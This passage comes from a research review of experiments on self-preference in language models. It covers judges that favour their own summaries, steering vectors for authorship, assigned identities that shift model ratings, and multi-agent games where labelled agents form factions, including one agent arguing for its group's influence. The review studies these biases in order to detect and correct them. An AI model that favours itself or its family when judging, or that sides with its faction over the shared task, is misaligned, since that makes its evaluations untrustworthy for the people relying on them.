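The control models fall on the same line relating recognition to preference as the other models. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between the two is not just a product of recognition training. But if every kind of training changes both scores together, something other than recognition may be causing the changes.

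One possible explanation is confidence, since the self-recognition and self-preference scores are both averages of probabilities. A judge that gives its own summary a 55% chance in every pair scores 0.55. If training multiplies the logarithm of its odds by ten, it still picks the same summaries, but its score rises to 0.88. If a model already leaned slightly toward its own text on both measures, greater confidence alone would therefore raise both scores. GPT-3.5 did become more confident with training.

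Training must have changed which summaries GPT-3.5 picked, because the published counts of its choices limit how much greater confidence could have raised its preference score. Before training, when shown each pair of XSUM summaries in both orders, it consistently preferred its own summary for 30% of pairs and the other summary for 12%. In the remaining 58%, its choice depended on the order. If it had become completely certain of these choices, its score would have been 0.59, which is the 30% plus half of the 58%. If it had also lost its position bias, and the order-dependent pairs had then split like the others, the score would have been about 0.72. The score after training was 0.90. On CNN articles, untrained GPT-3.5 leaned against its own summaries, so more confidence would have lowered its scores there.

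It is harder to dismiss the possibility that training gave the models a single habit for answering both the recognition and preference questions. The prompts for these questions and for the control tasks all had nearly the same opening and asked for a "1" or a "2". After learning to answer "1", GPT-3.5 did so for every pair on both questions. Some trained models even produced news summaries that contained only the characters "1" and "2". A model that has learned to pick its own summary may likewise keep picking it when asked about quality, in which case both scores would measure the same habit.

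The results of the length training fit this account. GPT-3.5's CNN summaries were presumably shorter than most of the others, so a model that always picked the longer summary would rarely pick its own on either question. But the results also fit the original hypothesis if the model now mistook longer summaries for its own and liked them for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model may recognize itself partly by length, in which case training on length would also train recognition. Both accounts predict that the scores move together, so the controls can't be used to distinguish between them.

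### Does liking a text lead a model to claim it?

Even before fine-tuning, the more confidently GPT-3.5 identified an XSUM summary as its own, the more it tended to prefer that summary, with a rank correlation of 0.41. A habit learned during fine-tuning can't explain this correlation, but the model could have identified summaries as its own because it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues tested one version of this reverse explanation, that models recognize their own outputs because those outputs really are better. They had judges compare summaries written by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. Excluding runs that damaged the model's writing, the judges' average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, so training had not improved the models' writing. However, the judges in the main experiment compared summaries written before the training, whose quality could not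 have changed. The test also doesn't show whether a judge tends to claim as its own whatever text it considers better.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models asked to identify their own writing do tend to claim the better text. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. Models recognized their own work best when the competing text came from a model that the public rates as weaker. Against higher-rated models, they often did worse than guessing, apparently because they claimed the better text. The researchers also asked the models which text in each pair was better. Depending on the kind of text, differences in how often models preferred their own work accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in their recognition scores.

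Most judges still did better than chance when the competing model had the same public rating, so perceived quality is not their only cue. They might also be using something as simple as length, which the study did not control for.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, raise the related possibility that a model writes in a style it considers good, as a person might imitate an admired author. It would then prefer its own texts for their style, whether or not it recognized them as its own.

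### Teaching a judge to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the training experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 30B. After training, the models chose their own text more often when asked about quality. In pairwise comparisons, the median increase was 25 percentage points.

In a second test, each judge ranked its own response among those of all the other models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Pairwise recognition training on ordinary chatbot conversations moved GPT-OSS's responses up by an average of 0.76 places in its own ranking, and Qwen's by 0.45. This is better evidence than the original line because a habit of answering "1" or "2" can't directly produce a ranking.

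Llama's results are closer to what such a habit would produce. Its preference for its own text in pairs rose by an average of 31 points across the training conditions, but in five of seven conditions it ranked its own responses lower than before. The other two models' rankings shifted most when the training format resembled the judging task.

The most informative variation trained judges to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's text, it ranked Qwen's responses 1.14 places higher. Qwen learned to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model and then ranked that model's responses 0.33 places higher. Greater general confidence would have strengthened the judges' existing preferences, so it can't easily explain why each judge's preference shifted toward the model whose text it had learned to claim.

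But the judges learned both to pick out a certain model's style and to call it their own. Either could have raised the ranking, since hundreds of training steps had rewarded the judge for selecting that style. A further control could train GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's. If GPT-OSS then raised its ranking of Qwen's responses by the same amount, ownership would not be needed to explain the effect.

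Training may also create a link between self-recognition and favoritism that is weak or absent in ordinary models. In the control by Roytburg and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without this training did not favor their own inferior summaries over another model's. Across all the study's experiments, judges that were uncertain about their own inferior answers were about equally uncertain about those of other models (a correlation of 0.85), so there was no sign that recognition made them more confident.

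### Reversing the names on the summaries

In another test, without further training the models, Panickssery and colleagues added the name of the source after each summary. The names were either correct or swapped. If a model favors text it believes is its own, its preference should follow the name.

| Preference score for the model's own summary | No names | Correct names | Reversed names |
|---|---|---|---|
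| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, both GPT models switched to the summary labeled with their own name. GPT-4's figures fit the recognition hypothesis well. It scored the summary with its name 0.73 when the label was correct and 0.68 when it was false, and it had scored its own summary 0.71 without names. The name seems to have replaced whatever had guided its choice before. However, the name "GPT-4" might also attract votes because of the product's reputation, as names did in Saraf and colleagues' blog-post experiment.

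On CNN, reversing the names changed the GPT models' preferences by only five or six points, so GPT-4's strong preference for its own CNN summaries must have come mainly from the text. Adding names greatly increased Llama 2's preference for its own summaries, by the same amount whether the names were correct or reversed. The mere presence of a name apparently changed its choices, which is another reason to include a meaningless placebo label in such tests.

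### Changing the model's internal activations

Training changes a model permanently and in ways that are hard to trace. Researchers can also intervene while the model is running, by changing its activations. These are long lists of numbers, one for each token of the text, that every layer of the model uses and adds to. Some properties of the text or the task correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in such a direction, and adding it to the activations shifts the model toward the corresponding property.

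Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, computed a steering vector for authorship. (Nina Panickssery is a different researcher from Arjun Panickssery, who led the training experiment.) They showed Llama 3 8B texts by itself and by people, one at a time, and asked who had written each. They kept 290 pairs in which it had answered correctly about both texts, and calculated

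$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{own}} - h_i^{\text{human}}\right) \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at a given layer, and *v* is the average difference between the model's own texts and the human ones. In the second formula, the researchers scale *v* to a length of 1 and add it to the activations with strength *α*. A negative *α* pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The researchers also removed from *v* anything that only distinguished one answer from another, such as "A" from "B" or "I" from "someone".

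If a model's activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, they might average (3, 1) on the model's own texts and (1, 1) on human texts. The difference is (2, 0), which gives the vector (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Steering with a strength of 4 turns (1, 1) into (5, 1). Removing the vector sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

When the researchers added the vector at layers 14 to 16 with moderate strength, the model claimed every text, whoever had written it. When they subtracted it, the model denied writing any of them. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, so it does not simply make the model agreeable. Removing the vector at layer 16 lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%. The share fell similarly for its own texts and for others, so the removal changed the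 model's willingness to claim texts more than its ability to tell them apart.

A method called coloring comes closer to changing recognition itself. It adds the vector to the tokens of a text while the model reads it and leaves the activations for the answer alone. The model then tended to claim the colored text as its own, even when it had to choose between two texts and neither answer was a statement about itself. Removing the vector from the texts had only a modest effect, lowering the model's confidence in the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

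### What the authorship vector represents

When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, Llama 3 8B could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell them from other chatbots' texts. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that pointed in the opposite direction were unpleasant or highly technical. The vector may therefore largely represent sounding like a helpful chatbot. This would make it relevant to AI favoritism in general, but a judge might also reward a colored text for seeming more pleasant.

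The experiment also separates recognition from predictability. Llama 3 8B's own texts were more predictable to it than human texts, yet its claims of authorship hardly depended on perplexity, with correlations of at most 0.16. It would often have done better by claiming the more predictable text. This is compatible with the perplexity account of Wataoka and colleagues, which doesn't require recognition.

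Ackerman and Panickssery measured only whether the model claimed to have written a text. It would be easier to judge whether recognition causes preference if someone applied the self-recognition vector to one of two texts as the model read them, then asked the model which was better.

### Steering preference directly

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, computed steering vectors from a judge's preferences instead. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models also voted on which summary was better. The researchers classed the judge's vote for its own summary as justified if most of those models agreed and unjustified if most preferred GPT-3.5's.

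They made one vector by subtracting the average activations for biased votes from those for unbiased votes. They made the other by repeatedly adjusting a vector until it made the judge reverse a set of biased votes. They tested both vectors with and without labels telling the judge which summary was its own, and compared them with fine-tuning the judge on the majority's choices. The table shows how many votes each method reversed. An ideal method would reverse every vote in the first column and none in the other two.

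| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector reversed almost all of the judge's votes for itself, justified or not, and left most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged, so it pushed the judge toward GPT-3.5 rather than making it fair. The adjusted vector without labels reversed about half of the judge's good decisions. Fine-tuning corrected fewer unjustified votes than the other methods without labels, but it was much better at preserving good decisions.

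Many of the unjustified votes also may not have been mistakes. When Barzdukas and colleagues had people check the majority's verdicts, the human checkers agreed with 80% of all verdicts but only 44% of the "unjustified" ones.

Even a vector that removed only unjustified votes would not test whether recognition had caused them. The researchers built the vectors from votes and measured their effect on votes, without asking the judge which summary it had written. A vector might reduce votes for the judge's own summaries by making it less sensitive to their length, vocabulary or choice of facts, which would work equally well if the judge did not know who had written them. To test recognition, an experimenter has to change it and then see whether preference changes. The authorship vector from Llama 3 8B would suit this test, and the experimenter could also ask the steered judge about authorship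 to check that recognition had changed as intended.

### Telling a model which model it is

Lehr and colleagues kept the names being rated fixed and changed which model the judge was told it was. If GPT-4o rates "Claude" more highly when told that it is Claude than when told that it is ChatGPT, the reputation of the name "Claude" can't explain the difference.

The idea came from a failed replication. The researchers gave models a list of positive and negative words, such as "joy" and "failure", and had them write one of two model names after each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired GPT with the positive words and Gemini with the negative ones 98% of the time. Through the programming interface that most researchers use, it did so 53% of the time, close to chance. The website's hidden instructions apparently identify the model as ChatGPT, but the programming interface adds no such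 statement. Without one, GPT-4o readily identified itself as Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was.

The researchers then added one line to the instructions that told the model, truly or falsely, who it was.

| Word choices that favor the model's real name | Told its real identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
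| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 90% | 12% |

The preference reversed in three of the four comparisons and nearly disappeared in the fourth. It also followed the name of an invented model, Kingo, which the models could not have known anything about. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name alone was not enough.

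A model might still be role-playing, since a character called ChatGPT could be expected to speak well of ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the effect. They conclude that role-playing does not explain the effect, but a model could be playing a ChatGPT that considers itself neutral. Word association gives the model little information besides the names, which may make the effect unusually large.

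The effects were smaller on more realistic tasks. The models rated job applicants who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and they rated products built on different AI models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned identity. For example, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot from 1 to 7. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-powered version 4.77 and the Gemini-powered version 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12.

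The arithmetic for swapped labels also applies here. GPT's lead is 0.15 under the true identity and −0.55 under the false one. Half the difference, 0.35, is the effect of the assigned identity, and the mean, −0.20, is a preference for the Gemini product that doesn't depend on who the model believes it is. A test with only the true identity would have shown a slight preference for GPT without revealing the larger effect of identity.

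The models hadn't written any of the texts in these tasks, so the results show that an assigned identity can direct a model's preferences, but not that it causes a model to prefer its own text when the texts are unlabeled. In the summary experiments, the untrained GPT-4 favored its own summaries without any name in the prompt. A model that doesn't know its name may still respond to its own style or to the word "you".

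Telling judges who they are would also help to interpret Popov's filename experiment, where a judge may not have connected its own brand with itself. Each judge could rate the same files when told its true identity, when told a false one and when told neither.

### Asking an author to accept a correction

Khullar and colleagues found that authorship implied by context can matter more than authorship stated in words.

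Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for an effect of real authorship on a task with checkable answers. Models wrote drafts that had to obey rules such as using no commas or writing everything in capitals. A computer program found drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A second model also accepted or rejected the edit, but it saw the draft in a new conversation that didn't mention who had written it. Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

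Models from four families wrote 85 drafts for the main test. Authors rejected 15.3% of the good corrections, and the second models rejected 20.4%. If authors defended their own work, their rate should have been higher. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no detectable self-preference. Taken at face value, the interval means that the authors' rejection rate could be at most 2.7 points higher than the second models' rate.

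However, the second model always came from a different family, so the comparison mixes authorship with how strict each model is in general.

| Author | Author rejects the correction | Other model rejects it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 points |

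All four author models rejected corrections at about the same rate, while the rates for the other models ranged from 9% to 44%. The negative average therefore comes largely from strict models in the comparison group, and their strictness could mask some self-preference in the author models. A fresh copy of the author model would be a better comparison because it would be equally strict in general and differ only in not having written the draft.

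An early pilot did use the same model for both roles, telling it that a draft was its own or another AI's. It accepted 44.3% of good corrections to "its own" drafts and 43.5% of good corrections to the other AI's. But the pilot covered only 11 drafts, and the models had often rejected corrections because several corrections fixed the same problem.

When authors did reject a good correction, they nearly always said that it was inadequate or damaged something else, such as the rhyme scheme of a limerick. The author said it preferred its original wording in only one of 39 cases. These explanations are weak evidence of fairness, since a judge that favored its own draft could also justify itself by faulting the edit. The task also leaves little room for taste, because it involves checkable details such as whether a sentence contains a comma. Guey and Bougault note that they did not test revisions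 of style or argument, where earlier studies found self-preference to be strongest.

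## Relabeling partners in games and group tasks

Style (how a partner's messages read), true identity (the model or person behind them) and labels are harder to separate in group tasks than in studies of finished texts. Relabeling a finished text does not change it, but an agent working in a group can react to its own label and to how others treat it, so a false label may change what it says and does next.

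Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, varied the labels while keeping the models the same. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. Some groups had equal numbers from each family, and in others one family had the most agents.

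### Two games and a science quiz

In Leader Election, the agents choose one of themselves to speak for the group. Each round, every agent votes for a candidate and sends its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another, and each removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group wins when the number of remaining agents falls to the size of the smallest family.

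The quiz uses 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. It follows the rules of Leader Election, except that each agent also gives an answer and the elected leader's answer counts as the group's. In all three tasks the agents succeed or fail together, and the prompt gives them no reward for helping their own family.

Without labels, the prompt calls an agent "agent_3" and lists its peers by number. With true labels, the prompt also gives the model family of every agent, including the one reading it. With shuffled labels, every agent gets the name of a family it doesn't belong to. Del Giudice and colleagues also replaced the family names with colors such as teal and coral, which carry no reputation.

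### Measuring who agrees with whom

The researchers turned each run into an agreement graph, a network with an arrow from each agent to every agent it contacted. The weight of an arrow is

$$w(i \to j) = \frac{\text{times } j \text{ cast the same vote in the next round}}{\text{times } i \text{ sent its vote to } j}$$

If agent 1 sends its vote to agent 2 five times, and agent 2 votes the same way in the next round on three of those occasions, the weight is 0.6. The researchers then compared the average weight between agents with the same label to the average between agents with different labels.

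A standard algorithm then searched the graph for clusters of agents that often agreed, using the number of matching votes instead of the rate. The alignment score, adjusted mutual information, measures how closely these clusters match the labels. It is 1 for an exact match and averages 0 for matches due to chance, so it can fall slightly below 0. A set of runs counted as factional only if both the weights and the clusters passed statistical tests.

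Both measures reflect contact as well as agreement. An agent that writes only to peers with its own label can have arrows only to them, and a pair with no contact counts as zero in the average weights. A matching vote also doesn't prove persuasion, since both agents may have already planned to vote that way. The graph therefore shows that a group has split, but not whether it split because agents trusted peers with the same label more or because they rarely wrote to anyone else.

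### Clusters follow the announced name

The table shows the alignment scores for groups of nine with equal family sizes. Each score averages many runs.

| Labels, and what the clusters are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, true families | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| True names | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled names, announced families | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
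| Shuffled names, true families | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| One color per family | 0.43 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Shuffled colors, announced colors | 0.28 | 0.95 | not tested |
| Shuffled colors, true families | −0.03 | −0.05 | not tested |

Across all group sizes in the two games, scores were 0.02 to 0.08 without labels and 0.24 to 0.76 with true names. With shuffled names, they were 0.18 to 0.69 for the announced families but 0.03 to 0.29 for the true families.

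Even the 0.29 results largely from the shuffling. It comes from groups with four, three and two members per family. If every agent must get a false name and the number of agents under each name stays the same, all members of one family always get the same false name. A cluster that follows that name will then also match a true family. With colors, the researchers made sure that no family shared one color, and the match with true families disappeared.

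The color results also show that reputation is not necessary for a split. In Exclusion, shuffled colors even produced tighter clusters than shuffled names.

But in Leader Election, true names produced higher scores than shuffled ones at every group size. Agents with the same true name run on the same model, so they may reason alike once the label has brought them together. This would be an interaction between label and true identity, like the one Chae and colleagues looked for in the scores given to texts. The effect also depends on which models take part. Without Gemma, the groups still split, but the score for true names in balanced groups of nine fell from 0.53 to 0.27 in Leader Election and from 0.76 to 0.53 in Exclusion.

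### What the shuffle changes

Shuffling changes an agent's own label along with its partners' labels. Del Giudice and colleagues used the prompt from the games to ask each model which family it belonged to. Without a label, models named the right family in 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and gave their true family in only 11%. A Qwen agent labeled "Gemma" that sides with other "Gemma" agents may therefore be siding with what it believes is its own family. The low scores for true families show that a shared model doesn't create clusters by itself, but they don't show how agents would treat partners they knew were from their own family. To test that, a researcher could tell each agent its true family and shuffle only its partners' labels.

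The games may also encourage agents to use labels. In Exclusion, the group wins when the number of survivors equals the size of the smallest family, so agents who can see the families have an obvious plan to keep one and remove the rest. In Leader Election, the winner will be the only agent to communicate with humans, according to the prompt, which could make agents want a leader like themselves. One Qwen agent labeled "Gpt" argued that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". The agent seems to be defending its group's interests, although the game gave the group none. When agents know nothing else about one another, a label may also simply be the easiest thing to coordinate on.

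### Style cannot explain the split

Agents might side with partners whose writing feels familiar. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues computed how probable a peer's messages were to the agent's own model, a measure closely related to perplexity:

$$s_{\text{style}} = \frac{\text{sum of the log probabilities of the peer's messages}}{\text{number of characters in those messages}}$$

They then subtracted the average score for peers outside the agent's group from the average for peers inside it. The gap was at most 0.07 per character in groups of twelve. It appeared with and without labels, and when they shuffled the names, it followed the true family.

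Although this gap is small, a model could plausibly respond to it. If a token averages four characters, a gap of 0.07 per character makes other families' messages about a third more perplexing. The better argument against style is that agents don't cluster by it. Without labels, they don't form clusters even though the familiar style is present. With shuffled labels, familiar style would pull agents toward their true family, but they cluster with agents that share their announced name.

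To measure vote adoption, the researchers took the exact input an agent had received just before voting and computed the probability the agent's model assigned to the line with a peer's vote, such as "VOTE: agent_4". The gap between peers inside and outside the group was small without labels, grew with true names and followed the announced family when names were shuffled. In Leader Election with balanced groups of twelve, GPT-OSS agents had a gap of 0.10 per token without labels and 0.23 with true names. A gap of 0.23 means that each token of a vote by a peer with the same label was about 26% more probable than if the peer had a different label.

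The pattern varied by model. In Exclusion with true names, the same model's gap was −0.07, so it slightly favored the votes of other families.

By the time researchers measure adoption, the label has also shaped the conversation. An agent that has received three messages from agents with the same label urging it to back agent 4 will assign that vote a high probability partly because of the messages. A stricter test would freeze one conversation, change only the names in it and compute the probabilities again. The rest of the text would then stay the same when the label changes, which is the main advantage of experiments with finished texts.

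### The cost of showing names

Groups with true names took longer and failed more often. Each cell gives the figure without labels, then the figure with true names.

| Task and group size | Success | Rounds | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100%, 96% | 6.9, 9.8 | 91, 161 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99%, 86% | 7.2, 10.5 | 114, 208 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99%, 84% | 7.9, 10.9 | 216, 403 |
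| Exclusion, 9 | 100%, 89% | 12.0, 13.9 | 166, 227 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 82.5%, 50% | 17.3, 18.8 | 219, 295 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8%, 0% | 29.9, 30.0 | 623, 711 |
| Quiz, 9 | 82%, 75% | 8.4, 11.0 | 316, 346 |
| Quiz, 12 | 72%, 64% | 12.6, 14.5 | 395, 430 |

Across the games, Del Giudice and colleagues report 30% more rounds, 55% more tokens and a fall in success from 96% to 81%. The success figures omit the 25-agent version of Exclusion, which almost no group won under any condition. In the quiz, a group fails if its leader has the wrong answer or if it never elects a leader, so the lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents reasoned worse about science.

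The split is a plausible cause of these problems, but the names also give agents more to think and write about. A useful control would give every agent a different color. The agents would have just as many labels to discuss, but no shared label to form a group around. If the problems remained, factions would not be their main cause.

### Playing against one's own name

Games in which players exchange only numbers remove style altogether. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% before the players split it evenly. With two players, the payoff for one round is

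$$\text{payoff} = (10 - C) + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}$$

where *C* is the player's own contribution and *T* is the total. A contributed point returns 0.8 to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner. Both earn 16 if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing, but each does better in any one round by keeping its points.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the player's own model name, so the label varied while the true partner stayed the same. Some prompts also told the player to put collective welfare or its own payoff first. Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without reminding the players of the partner's name every round or asking for their reasoning.

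| Change in average contribution under the player's own name | Both collective, original | Both collective, reworded | Both selfish, original | Both selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the original version, the label made collective players less generous and selfish players more generous. A simple liking for oneself would have raised contributions in both cases. Long and Teplica consider the pattern largely preserved in the reworded version, but most of the differences in the table became much smaller and several reversed. The original effect seems to have depended heavily on the wording or the constant reminders.

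In a third experiment, four copies of the same model played together, so the own-name label was true. Collective copies of Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round under that label, whereas collective Claude players had contributed less under it when it was false. The number of players had also changed, and with four players a contributed point returns only 0.4 points to its giver, so the result doesn't show that true identity matters.

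The players may also not have recognized their own names, because the prompt didn't tell them which model they were. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o readily took itself for a Claude model when it wasn't told which model it was. Claude Sonnet 4 once reasoned that playing with "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested its opponent was "another AI". Comparing the results with games where the opponent has a rival model's name would help separate the effect of facing oneself from the effect of facing any named model.

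### Hiding who said what in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether an agent treats an answer differently when the prompt labels it as the agent's own. All the agents in a debate were copies of one model, so style and model family stayed fixed. The standard prompt introduced one answer as "your most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt called them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

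When the two answers differ, conformity is the share of cases in which the agent moves to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. Choi and colleagues model the difference between them as

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total}}$$

Each *α* is how strongly the agent already believed an answer, and each *w* is the extra weight that answer gets because of who gave it. The total is the sum of the agent's updated beliefs in all possible answers. Hiding authorship should make the two weights equal, so the researchers subtract the anonymous *Δ* from the standard *Δ* and call the result the identity bias.

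On medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a difference (*Δ*) of 0.608. When the answers were anonymous, the shares were 51.2% and 48.8%, for a *Δ* of 0.024. The identity bias, which is the difference between the two *Δ* values, was 0.584 in the peer's favor. The bias favored the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the opposite of self-preference.

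The anonymous result had to be near zero, apart from chance, because the agents are identical and keep no memory outside the prompt. An agent that sees two unattributed answers in random order cannot tell which was its own. The anonymous figures still measure the noise. They ranged from −0.157 to 0.111, so an identity bias below about 0.1 is hard to distinguish from chance. The large values for the Qwen models are well outside that range.

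The prompts differed in answer order as well as attribution. The standard prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, while the anonymous prompt shuffled them, so some of the apparent deference could be position bias. Randomizing the order in both prompts would remove that problem. The standard prompt also included an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" right after the other agent's view, which encourages a change of mind.

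Hiding authorship left accuracy largely unchanged. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, it made agents 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one and 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer.

Blinding is also harder in groups, because names can reach an agent by several routes. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, studied a system in which three agents score political statements and may revise their scores after seeing one another's. Removing model names only from this exchange changed the agents' tendency to move toward their peers by at most 0.018 points, on scales from −2 to +2. The agents could still see which model had supplied the fact-check. When Dietrich removed that name as well, an effect appeared that the partial blinding had missed. Its direction depended on whether the three agents were copies of one model.

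### Partners described as human

None of these experiments compares machine partners with human ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison using labels alone in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. (This is not the Wang team that studied search systems.) They adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people favor members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. An agent divides points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Low columns favor the first recipient, high columns favor the second, and the middle is roughly even.

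All 64 agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the first condition, they formed two groups. In the second, they formed a single group, and the prompt said that another group consisted entirely of humans. The conditions differed only in the description of the groups. No humans took part, and the recipients wrote nothing, so the agents had no partner's style or behavior to respond to.

When both groups consisted of agents, agents choosing between a member of each group picked column 4.67, 4.17 or 2.84 on average, depending on how much favoritism harmed the other group. Favoritism was strongest (2.84) where it harmed the other group least. For choices between two members of the same group, the averages were 6.5 to 6.9. When the other group was labeled "human", the averages for choices between groups were 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95, so the favoritism had disappeared. It returned when the researchers weakened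 the agents' belief that the other group was really human.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe a human is present. The prompts may also explain the result, because each agent's profile described it as a middle-school student with a name, a gender and hobbies. An agent playing a student may not regard "humans" as outsiders. Repeating the experiment with agents described as AI systems would show whether they still treat humans and machines equally.

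### Liking a partner and predicting it

A label can also change what an agent expects a partner to do. An agent might contribute more to a shared pool when its partner is labeled "another AI" because it likes AIs or because it expects them to contribute, and the contribution looks the same either way.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses a guessing game in which a model's expectations about its opponents can change its choice even though there is nobody to favor. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess 50 on average, the best guess is about 33, but if they work that out too, it is about 22, and so on toward zero. The opponents are labeled as humans in one prompt and as AI models in another. A model that expects AIs to reason further than humans should guess lower against them.

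Expectations may also explain some preferences for a model's own family. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed five models in seven work settings and measured how often they comforted, helped or protected another model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more for their own families, while Grok 4.3 did so less for its own. Averaged over settings, the gap between a model's own family and the others reached 13 percentage points. The labels were always true, so the recipient's name, style and behavior changed together. Cassel and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but note that a model may have good reason to trust a partner that reasons as it does. Shuffling the names, as Del Giudice and colleagues did, would show how much of the gap comes from the label.

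Researchers could separate expectation from liking by asking each agent to predict its partner's move before making its own. If two labels led to the same prediction but different contributions, expectation would not explain the difference. Researchers could also use a task like the division of points, where the recipients make no move in response. But Wang and colleagues told each agent that its own outcome depended on what others gave it, so an agent might still have hoped for favors in return.

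### The missing combination of real and announced humans

The equivalent of the two-by-two design for texts would have human and machine partners, each sometimes labeled "human" and sometimes "AI". Studies with human decision-makers come closer to this design than studies with AI agents.

| Study | Who decides | Announced partner | Real partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Trust Collides* | People | Human, rule-based AI or language model | Always a language model |
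| *Playing Against the Machine* | People | The real one | GPT-5.2 or a person |
| Long and Teplica | AI agents | "Another AI agent" or the player's own name | Always an AI agent |
| Wang and colleagues | AI agents | Agents or humans | Nobody who acts |

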